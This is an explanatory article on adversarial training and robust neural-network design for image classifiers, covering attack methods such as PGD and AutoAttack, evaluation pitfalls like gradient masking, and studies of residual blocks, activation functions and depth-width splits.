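# Robust architectures and adversarial training in image classifiers: residual networks, HYDRA and related designs

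## What are adversarial training and robust accuracy?

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can often make the network choose the wrong class by altering a picture so slightly that a person notices nothing. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy, and a simple attack cut that to 6.4 percent.

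Adversarial training counters this by attacking the training images and teaching the network to classify them correctly anyway. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers have mostly refined this training while keeping the network's design fixed. Fewer studies examine whether the design itself adds robustness.

### The perturbation budget and the min-max objective

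Any claim of robustness needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the image, called the perturbation budget. Without one, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. The most common budget uses the L-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 (on a scale where 255 becomes 1) lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8. An L2 budget instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

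The budget is one part of a threat model, which also specifies the attacker's goals and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker knows less and may only see the network's answers to queries. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a claim of robustness is often impossible to falsify without a stated threat model. They acknowledge that norm budgets match real attackers poorly, but argue that a network that fails within such a budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

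With the budget written as ε, Mądry and colleagues' objective for adversarial training is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct class and δ for the attacker's change. The loss L, usually cross-entropy, grows as the network gives the correct class less probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

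Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for a network of useful size, so training relies on approximations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeps only the sign, and moves each value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and corrects any overshoot:

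$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π returns every value to the permitted range. On small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2, so the projection is needed because the steps could move a value 14 away from its start. Suppose a pixel value was 100 in the original image, so it may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. If earlier steps have brought it to 107 and its gradient is 0.003, the next step moves it up to 109 because the gradient is positive, and the projection sets it back to 108. If a neighbouring value also started at 100 and is now 97 with a gradient of −4.1, the step moves it down to 95, and the projection leaves it unchanged. Both values move by 2 because the step uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size.

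After the last step, the training program computes the loss on the attacked image and updates the weights to reduce it. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which slows training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, report that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Using FGSM saves time, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images overfitted to that narrow set and had no robustness against PGD.

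The same experiments gave early evidence that robustness may depend on the network as well as the training. Small networks that could learn the task from unaltered images assigned every image to one class when trained against PGD. Larger networks reached a lower adversarial loss. These results are evidence about the effect of size, but not about other differences in design.

### TRADES and MART

Robustness has a price in clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts: images the network gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie within ε of the boundary between classes. Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

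$$L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x),\, f(x'))$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the difference between the network's output f(x) on the clean image and its output f(x′) on the attacked one, regardless of the correct class. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this penalty as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. MART, another common variant, puts extra weight on images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

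The coefficient 1/λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on an 18-layer network without changing the network's design, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20) rose from 26.5 to 50.6 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3 to 81.7 percent.

### Attacks and the meaning of robust accuracy

Strictly, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing this number exactly is intractable in general. Published figures therefore give the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy because every adversarial example found is a real error, but the attack may miss others.

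Much depends on the loss that the attack tries to raise. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss avoids some of this by working on the network's raw class scores z:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y) = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The CW loss is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the right one. The original CW attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier assign it to a chosen class. In work on adversarial training, "CW" often refers to the simpler method of running PGD on the CW loss, and Mądry and colleagues used it that way.

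AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from these parts:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a margin loss that stays the same when someone rescales the network's scores;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary;
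- Square Attack, a random search that queries the network's scores and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 networks from published defences, excluding those with random components. They found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one network, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

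Results from a single TRADES-trained network show how much the choice of attack matters. Zhang and colleagues attacked it in several ways with a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255, and Croce and Hein later added AutoAttack.

| Attack on the same network | Images still classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 84.92 |
| L-BFGS, an early optimisation attack | 81.58 |
| CW, as Zhang and colleagues ran it | 81.24 |
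| DeepFool, a search for the nearest class boundary | 61.38 |
| PGD-20 | 56.61 |
| PGD with 1,000 steps | 56.43 |
| AutoAttack | 53.08 |

The accuracies span 28 points, although the weights are the same. An attack's name doesn't reliably indicate its strength either. CW is nearly the weakest attack in this table, but on Mądry and colleagues' network it was almost as strong as PGD-20, with robust accuracies of 46.8 and 45.8 percent respectively. The budget matters just as much. Croce and Hein measured 48.0 percent robust accuracy for a classifier called JEM-10 at 4/255 and 9.9 percent at 8/255. A robust accuracy therefore means very little unless the attack and budget are also reported.

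RobustBench is a public leaderboard designed to make such figures comparable. It fixes the L-infinity budget at 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for large ones, and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves. They exclude classifiers whose gradients with respect to the input are generally zero, that make random choices while classifying, or that solve an optimisation problem for each image. These features usually hamper standard attacks without adding much robustness. The maintainers also mark networks trained on extra data and record any lower figure that another attack achieves, because AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. One network had a robust accuracy of 18.5 percent under AutoAttack but only 7.4 percent under Square Attack with 30 random restarts.

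### Gradient masking and certified accuracy

An attack may fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't help the attack find it. The second case is called gradient masking, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) ranks it among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and they broke six of those completely and one partially. The seven did not include adversarial training as practised by Mądry and colleagues.

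Athalye and colleagues observe that a network's design can mask gradients unintentionally, and some designs proposed as robust turned out only to mask gradients. Warning signs include a one-step attack beating an iterative one, an attacker who sees only the outputs beating one who sees the whole model, and a competent attack failing on some images even with no limit on how much it can change them.

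Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof, or a statistical guarantee, rules out every successful attack within the budget, so it does not depend on which attacks are tried. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, often quite a loose one, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. In favourable cases the two nearly meet. For one network trained on handwritten digits with certification in mind, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32 percent and measured 93.96 percent under AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy must lie between those figures.

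### Residual networks and the test images

Most of the designs at issue are variations on the residual network, whose unit is the residual block:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

In a residual block, F is a short stack of convolutions, layers that slide small filters across the image. A shortcut carries the block's input x past the stack, and the block adds it to the stack's output, giving y = F(x) + x. If F outputs zero, the input passes through unchanged. The derivative of y is 1 plus the derivative of F, so the training signal can also pass back through many blocks without vanishing.

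A wide residual network has a single convolution, the stem, followed by three stages of blocks. The first blocks of the second and third stages each halve the height and width of the image representation and double the number of channels (the parallel feature maps in a layer). In the name WRN-28-10, the 10 means that the stages have ten times the standard 16, 32 and 64 channels, or 160, 320 and 640. The 28 is the number of convolutional layers. Each stage has four blocks of two convolutions, which makes 24, and the other four are the stem and three small convolutions that resize the shortcuts. By the same count, WRN-70-16 has eleven blocks per stage.

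The experiments repeatedly use four image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in a hundred classes. SVHN contains house-number digits cropped from street photographs, also at 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, and networks typically process them at around 224 by 224 pixels.

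### Three claims about a design, and a fair test

Papers on robust designs make three different claims, and readers easily run them together.

One is that a design reaches higher robust accuracy at equal computation, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOPs) per image. Another is that it reaches equal robust accuracy with fewer parameters, meaning fewer stored weights. Huang and colleagues advertise their networks on both grounds, as more robust than standard ones and as half the size in parameters. But parameters and computation can come apart completely. In WRN-28-10, a typical convolution in the first stage has 230,400 weights and applies them at 1,024 positions; one in the last stage has 3,686,400 weights and applies them at 64. Both need about 236 million multiplications, yet the later one stores sixteen times as many weights. A designer can therefore halve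 the parameters and save very little computation. (HYDRA, which also promises smaller robust networks, is a method for pruning connections and not a new layout of layers.)

The strongest claim is that a design is robust without adversarial training. This claim needs different evidence, because the networks being compared have not learned from the same attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one successful attack, so the defender must show that none can succeed.

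A fair test of a design that uses adversarial training changes only the design and keeps the loss, data, training length, computation and attack fixed. Changing the TRADES coefficient alone moved robust accuracy by 24 points, far more than most designers claim for a new block. Extra data helps any network. Huang and colleagues' best AutoAttack result rises from 61.1 to 63.7 percent when they add 500,000 outside images. Training length matters because of robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while training continues, so the choice of when to stop can favour one network over another. Computation has to match because larger networks tend to be more robust whatever their layout. Repeated runs also help, because a gain of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

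Comparing two networks under the same attack can rank them wrongly if the attack is weak. In Croce and Hein's results, two CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies of 57.1 and 51.7 percent under the cross-entropy version of their PGD attack, but 43.5 and 49.3 percent under the full AutoAttack.

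## Which parts of a residual block affect robustness under adversarial training?

The block in a standard wide residual network has only two 3-by-3 convolutions and a shortcut. In a study presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether a different block would do better under the same training. Their study comes close to the fair test described above. They adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks, 855 of which varied only in depth or width, which the next section covers. The experiments on the block itself used far fewer networks.

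### The set-up of the study

By default, the study's networks use 3-by-3 convolutions, batch normalisation (which rescales each channel to a common mean and spread) and the ReLU activation (which replaces negative values with zero). Each experiment changes one of these parts.

Most of the experiments train for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and minimise the TRADES loss with a coefficient of 6 on the penalty. They produce each attacked image with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, within a budget of 8/255, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. A longer recipe, which matters below for activation functions, runs for 400 epochs with larger batches and keeps a running average of the weights.

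Huang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. They compared blocks at four network sizes, from WRN-28-10 with 36.5 million parameters to WRN-70-16 with 267 million, and repeated each experiment with different random seeds. For the largest networks on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy under a 40-step CW attack is 0.1 to 0.3 points, so a one-point gain is unlikely to be noise.

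### Activation order and the bottleneck block

A designer can place the activation after each convolution (post-activation) or before it (pre-activation). The difference matters most where the shortcut rejoins the block. With post-activation, the block adds its input to the output of its convolutions and then applies ReLU to the sum, which sets every negative value to zero before the next block. With pre-activation, the sum goes to the next block unchanged, so a value can travel along the shortcuts through a whole stage.

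Under adversarial training, pre-activation improved the basic block substantially. Other blocks gained only slightly, and only at some network sizes. The basic-block baseline in the results below already uses pre-activation, so this finding is a reason to keep it but does not account for any of the gains reported there.

The usual bottleneck block has about as many weights as a basic block, but its shortcut carries four times as many channels. A basic block applies two 3-by-3 convolutions to c channels, and each needs 9c² weights, for a total of 18c². The bottleneck block receives 4c channels. A 1-by-1 convolution, which mixes channels at each position without using neighbouring positions, reduces them to c. A 3-by-3 convolution then works on those c channels, and another 1-by-1 convolution restores the 4c. These three convolutions need 4c² + 9c² + 4c² = 17c² weights.

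The basic block was more robust than the bottleneck in small networks, but the bottleneck overtook it as the networks grew. An inverted bottleneck, which widens the channels in the middle of the block instead of narrowing them, was not the best choice at any size, and Huang and colleagues dropped it. They then added three more changes to the bottleneck, one after another. The table gives their results for the largest networks, which have eleven blocks in each stage.

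| Block | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 (%) | CIFAR-10, CW (%) | CIFAR-100, CW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 | 85.51 | 56.78 | 54.52 | 27.24 |
| Bottleneck | 265 | 85.47 | 57.49 | 55.07 | 28.61 |
| + aggregated convolution | 265 | 85.47 | 57.50 | 55.53 | 28.80 |
| + hierarchical convolution | 262 | 86.29 | 59.48 | 56.94 | 29.65 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation with an extra skip | 270 | 86.55 | 60.48 | 57.78 | 29.91 |

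All five networks need between 38.8 and 39.4 billion floating-point operations per image, so the comparison holds both computation and parameters nearly constant. The full set of changes raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.26 points under CW and by a point on clean images. Improving both is unusual, because the training methods in the previous section mostly lowered clean accuracy while increasing robustness. Huang and colleagues put the gain from the block alone at about 3 points under AutoAttack, but they give step-by-step figures only for PGD-20 and CW.

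### Aggregated and hierarchical convolution

In an ordinary convolution, every output channel depends on every input channel. Aggregated convolution splits the channels into groups, convolves each group separately and joins the results. With four groups, it needs a quarter of the weights, because each filter uses only the channels in its own group. The parameter count in the table stays at 265 million, so extra channels must have made up for the saved weights.

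The evidence that aggregated convolution improves robustness is weak. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by 0.46 points under CW but not at all under PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 32.08 to 31.63 percent. Robustness also fell when Huang and colleagues put aggregated convolution into the basic block of a small network, so any benefit depends on the bottleneck around it.

Hierarchical convolution also splits the channels into groups, eight in this study, but connects them in a chain. Each group adds the previous group's output to its own input before it convolves. A value in the last group can therefore pass through seven 3-by-3 filters in a row and depend on a 15-by-15 window of positions. A value in an early group depends on a much smaller window. The block then joins the groups, so its output mixes fine detail with coarse structure.

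Hierarchical convolution adds more than any other step on CIFAR-10, with gains of 1.41 points under CW and 1.98 under PGD-20. On CIFAR-100, however, switching to the bottleneck adds more under CW, at 1.37 points compared with 0.85 for hierarchical convolution.

Huang and colleagues show the gain by experiment but do not explain it. Another of their experiments suggests that it does not come from larger windows pooling evidence from more pixels. They trained networks with all 64 combinations of 3-by-3, 5-by-5, 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 filters across the three stages, and larger filters did not generally improve robustness. Larger filters began to help noticeably only after they enlarged the images to 128 by 128 pixels, and robust accuracy was then lower than on the smaller images. Chaining several narrow convolutions inside one block may matter more than the size of the window, which would fit the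 study's separate finding that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones that use the same amount of computation.

### Squeeze-and-excitation

Squeeze-and-excitation is an add-on that reweights channels for each image. It averages each channel over all positions, passes the averages through two small layers to get a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies the channel by that weight. In ordinary training, this almost always improves a residual network. Under adversarial training, it lowered the bottleneck network's accuracy against the CW attack from 55.07 to 54.52 percent, which cancelled the entire gain from the bottleneck, even though it added 31 million parameters. It also lowered clean accuracy by 0.91 points.

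Huang and colleagues conjecture that the add-on suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. Their remedy is an extra skip connection around it. Written out, with F for the block's stack of convolutions, the standard and the modified block compute

$$y = x + s \odot F(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = x + F(x) + s \odot F(x) = x + (1+s)\odot F(x)$$

where ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own weight. The standard version can switch a channel off completely. In the modified version the multiplier lies between 1 and 2, so no channel can fall below full strength and none can gain more than a factor of two on another. An attacker who shifts a channel's average has much less to work with. The modified version reached 55.95 percent with the same number of parameters, and 56.05 percent with narrower inner layers that add only 8 million.

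Huang and colleagues also tried three other positions for the add-on. Placing it right after the 3-by-3 convolution gave 54.77 percent, and placing it on the shortcut gave 54.94 percent. Placing it before the block's convolutions gave 55.32 percent, slightly better than no add-on, although accuracy under PGD-20 fell by 0.18 points. Their statement that all earlier variants reduce robustness is therefore a little too strong, and most of these differences are small enough to be noise. The gain from the extra skip is more reliable, at close to one point both when the add-on joins a plain bottleneck and when it is added last, after the other changes.

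None of this tests the conjecture about suppression directly. The conjecture predicts the better result from bounded weights, but the extra skip also makes the network easier to train in other ways. On ImageNet, other researchers give the opposite advice about squeeze-and-excitation, which a later section examines.

### Smooth activations depend on the recipe

Changing the activation function adds no weights. ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, with a sharp corner at zero. Smooth alternatives round off this corner. Softplus is ln(1 + eˣ), SiLU (also called Swish) is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x.

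Cihang Xie and colleagues reported in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) that smooth activations make adversarially trained networks more robust on ImageNet. According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026), Xie's team credited better gradients for generating the training attacks. The reasoning is that a smooth function's slope changes gradually, whereas a tiny change to ReLU's input can flip its slope from 0 to 1. With ReLU, the gradient from one PGD step may therefore send the next step in the wrong direction, and the network learns from weaker attacks.

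Several groups confirmed the advantage of smooth activations over ReLU, but mostly on CIFAR-10, with small networks and one fixed set of training choices. Huang and colleagues suspected that the training choices affected the result. They tried three strengths of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every update, for each activation. They then compared the activations, each at its best weight decay, across network sizes and on all three datasets. Under the basic recipe, ReLU was as good as or better than the smooth functions in most cases. Under the 400-epoch recipe on CIFAR-10, smooth functions, especially SiLU, were meaningfully better than ReLU, but the final block still uses ReLU.

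Smooth activations worked well only when Huang and colleagues exempted batch normalisation's learned scale and shift from weight decay. After standardising a channel, batch normalisation multiplies the values by the scale and adds the shift.

The shapes of the two functions may explain this. Multiplying ReLU's input by 0.1 multiplies its output by 0.1, so a smaller scale doesn't change how ReLU behaves. SiLU, however, is approximately x/2 + x²/4 near zero, and the squared term becomes negligible as x shrinks, leaving almost a straight line. If weight decay shrinks the scale, SiLU's inputs cluster in this region and the network loses much of its ability to represent complicated functions. An earlier comparison that applied weight decay to these parameters may therefore have measured the effect of weight decay as much as that of the activation.

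Neither alternative to batch normalisation improved robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks with batch normalisation reached 16.25 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 13.01 percent for group normalisation, which standardises groups of channels within a single image, and 8.18 percent for instance normalisation, which standardises each channel separately. On CIFAR-10, batch and group normalisation were nearly equal, at 51.43 and 51.23 percent.

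### Curvature as an explanation

Yu and colleagues propose that what matters is how sharply an activation bends, whether or not it is smooth. They measure this by the largest value of its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. To vary it they use a family of functions with an adjustable parameter α, one form of which is

$$\sigma_\alpha(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 1 this activation function is SiLU, and it approaches ReLU as α grows. Its second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals α/2. The family has two other forms, whose maximum second derivatives are α/4 and α.

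They trained an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 for every whole-number α from 1 to 50 in each of the three forms. They used DAJAT, which combines adversarial training with data augmentation, and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. The three forms gave different curves when they plotted robust accuracy against α, but the curves nearly coincided when they plotted it against the largest second derivative, for values below 15. Robustness peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. The same range was best with two other training methods, including TRADES, as well as on WRN-28-10 and on CIFAR-100.

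| Activation (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10) | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite, at the corner | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| ELU, an exponential variant of ReLU | 1.0 | 78.39 | 43.11 |
| Adjustable function with α = 14 | 7 | 87.24 | 54.79 |

The best-performing function is ReLU with a barely rounded corner. For an input of −0.2, it returns about −0.01, compared with 0 for ReLU and −0.09 for SiLU. For an input of 0.2, it returns 0.19, compared with 0.2 for ReLU and 0.11 for SiLU. This would help explain the conflicting reports about smooth activations, since by this measure the popular ones bend far too gently and ReLU too abruptly.

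A gain of 3.4 points over ReLU without adding weights would rival the whole gain Huang and colleagues got by redesigning the block. But Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, and they chose the best curvature for their own family of functions after a wide sweep, while testing each rival function in a single fixed form. The robustness of the rival functions also doesn't consistently follow their curvature. ELU bends more than GELU and is 8.6 points less robust, so the overall shape of the function must matter as well.

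Their explanation runs through the sharpness of the loss, meaning how quickly it rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Earlier research links flatter minima to better performance on new images. For a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss, they derive the second derivative of the loss with respect to a hidden weight w:

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2} = \big(v\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2 + (f-y)\,v\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2$$

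Here x is the input that w multiplies, z is the hidden unit's total input, v is the unit's outgoing weight, and f − y is the error in the output. The activation's second derivative σ″ appears directly, multiplied by the error, which tends to stay large during adversarial training. They then measured the typical size of these second derivatives in ResNet-18 and found it smallest when the activation's curvature was between 4 and 10, the range where robustness also peaks.

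The match is suggestive, but these measurements come from networks trained with ordinary rather than adversarial training. The formula also accounts for only half the pattern, since it gives a reason for the loss to sharpen when curvature is high but not when it is low. Yu and colleagues argue that the network becomes too close to linear to learn well when curvature is low, and clean accuracy does drop there.

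However, the adjustable function satisfies σ_α(x) = σ₁(αx)/α, so a network can turn SiLU into the sharper version by multiplying its input by α and dividing its output by α. Where batch normalisation comes just before the activation and a convolution just after it, the learned scale and the convolution's weights can do exactly this. A low-curvature activation therefore limits what training is likely to reach, especially when weight decay holds the scale down, but not what such a layer can represent. Huang and colleagues' result on weight decay and Yu and colleagues' result on curvature may reflect the same effect, and an experiment that varied weight decay and curvature together could settle this.

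### Amplifying and attenuating activations

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, leave the activation function alone and rescale its output. Their module, A3, sits after the last group of blocks and, like squeeze-and-excitation, reweights channels for each image. It averages each channel, passes the averages through one learned layer, and sorts the channels into two sets with a nearly binary mask. It then adds up the absolute activations over all channels (s₁) and over the masked channels (s₂), and computes

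$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

In attenuation mode, A3 multiplies the masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. Suppose the activations sum to 1,000 and the masked channels account for 300. Then f is about 0.83, so the masked channels keep 17 percent of their strength and the others keep 83 percent. In amplification mode, A3 multiplies the masked channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f.

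The network classifies test images in attenuation mode only. During training, two extra losses use the amplified output as a negative example. One penalises the network when the attenuated output on an attacked image has a higher cross-entropy than the amplified output. The other pulls the attenuated outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image together and pushes them away from the amplified output.

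A3 raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.12 to 58.66 percent on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose less than a third as much, from 44.28 to 47.28 percent. The AutoAttack gain was 2.3 points with TRADES, 1.4 with MART, and 3.4 on WRN-34-10 with standard adversarial training. The module adds 0.27 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.17 million.

The gap between the two attacks is a reason for caution. On the ordinary network, AutoAttack finds adversarial examples for an additional 4.8 percent of the test images compared with PGD-20. On the A3 network, the difference is 11.4 percent. Gonçalves and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found none of the usual signs. Accuracy fell as they gave PGD more steps or a larger budget, and the gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than the other parts of AutoAttack. These checks make a complete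 failure of the gradients unlikely, but A3 may still make them less useful to PGD.

In another experiment, they switched the module off at test time but kept the trained weights, which helps to distinguish between the two possibilities.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.04 | 49.12 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
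| Trained with A3, module off | 85.11 | 51.56 | 51.62 | 46.72 |
| Trained with A3, module on | 84.37 | 58.66 | 52.33 | 47.28 |

Switching A3's module on adds 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.56 under AutoAttack, the stronger attack. The other 2.44 points of the AutoAttack gain remain with the module off, so they must come from the weights learned in training. Without the loss that compares the on and off modes, AutoAttack accuracy falls to 45.41 percent. A3's more reliable benefit therefore comes from the training that its design makes possible.

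The same comparison included two older modules, CAS and CIFS, which suppress channels that seem to carry the attacker's changes. With standard adversarial training on ResNet-18, they raised accuracy under PGD-20 to 50.02 and 51.30 percent, respectively, but lowered it under AutoAttack to 43.40 and 43.65 percent. They also lowered AutoAttack accuracy with TRADES and MART. These results lend some independent support to Huang and colleagues' conjecture that suppressing channels too strongly harms robustness.

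## How should depth and width be divided within a residual network?

A wide residual network gives each of its three stages the same number of blocks and the same widening factor. Two teams tested this even split under adversarial training by moving blocks and channels between stages. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) searched for better splits of one standard network. Shihua Huang and colleagues, whose block experiments are described in the previous section, later developed a rule for splitting networks of any size.

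### Cutting the last stage

Hanxun Huang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks in each stage. They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10, using Mądry and colleagues' objective with ten PGD steps and a budget of 8/255.

Under PGD-20, the standard layout ranked 45th. The top five networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage, and most had seven or nine in each of the first two. Total size predicted robustness poorly. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed by up to 6 points, and some of them beat networks with more than 80 million.

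In further experiments that varied one stage at a time, removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Narrowing the stages had much the same effect.

| Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Parameters (millions) | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-5-5, in the depth experiment | 10-10-10 | 46.16 | 87.06 | 51.43 |
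| 7-5-1 | 10-10-10 | 17.58 | 86.82 | 52.93 |
| 9-7-1 | 10-10-10 | 22.19 | 86.84 | 54.03 |
| 5-5-5, in the width experiment | 10-10-10 | 46.16 | 87.13 | 52.04 |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-6 | 24.10 | 86.80 | 53.57 |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 17.05 | 87.03 | 54.28 |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-2 | 12.66 | 86.79 | 53.95 |

The standard network appears twice, with results 0.6 points apart, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gains of 2.2 to 2.6 points are well above that. Choosing the best of 125 networks slightly inflates the top score, so the pattern across the top five is better evidence than the 9-7-1 network's exact score.

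The savings look larger in parameters than in computation. About 35 million of WRN-34-10's 46 million parameters are in the last stage. Reducing that stage's width factor from 10 to 4 removes 63 percent of the network's parameters but only about 28 percent of its multiplications. The 9-7-1 network has half the parameters of the standard one but requires about 14 percent more multiplications, because it has 17 blocks instead of 15 and a block of the standard width takes roughly the same computation in any stage.

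The last stage can be reduced only so far. Removing it entirely made the network 2 points less robust than WRN-34-10, while keeping one block with a width factor of 2 gave about the same robustness as WRN-34-10. Hanxun Huang and colleagues also tried all 25 combinations of their five best depth settings and five best width settings, and none beat width factors of 10-10-4 at the original depth.

### WRN-34-R and the cost of matching parameters

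The team then scaled all three widths together, keeping the 10-10-4 proportions. Halving them to 5-5-2 gave 54.07 percent accuracy under PGD-20 with 4.27 million parameters, less than a tenth of WRN-34-10's. Doubling them to 20-20-8 gave 55.35 percent, only 0.36 points more than the 10-10-4 network scored in the same experiment. They named the doubled network WRN-34-R.

The main comparison was between WRN-34-R and the standard network widened to WRN-34-12, so that both had close to 67 million parameters. With TRADES, WRN-34-R reached 53.46 percent under AutoAttack and WRN-34-12 reached 51.83 percent. WRN-34-R's gain over WRN-34-12 was 1.27 points with MART and 0.85 points with standard adversarial training.

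WRN-34-R has the same number of parameters as WRN-34-12 but uses about twice the computation, 19.1 billion operations per image compared with 9.6 billion, because its early stages are very wide. Shihua Huang and colleagues retrained both with TRADES and measured 53.23 percent accuracy under AutoAttack for WRN-34-R and 51.97 percent for WRN-34-12, a difference of 1.26 points. They also trained WRN-46-14, an evenly divided network that uses 18.6 billion operations, and measured 52.63 percent. At this similar level of computation, WRN-34-R leads by only 0.6 points, although WRN-46-14 has nearly twice as many parameters.

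The same cut gave smaller gains in other network families. It raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.81 points in VGG-11, an older design without shortcuts, and by 0.20 points in DenseNet-121, where each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. Hanxun Huang and colleagues also report a gain for a network found by automated search, but its published CW and AutoAttack figures match those of the modified DenseNet exactly, which suggests a copying error.

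### The Lipschitz explanation

Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain their results through the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's outputs can change with its inputs. It is the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If L is small and the correct class leads by a wide margin, no change within the budget can overturn the answer.

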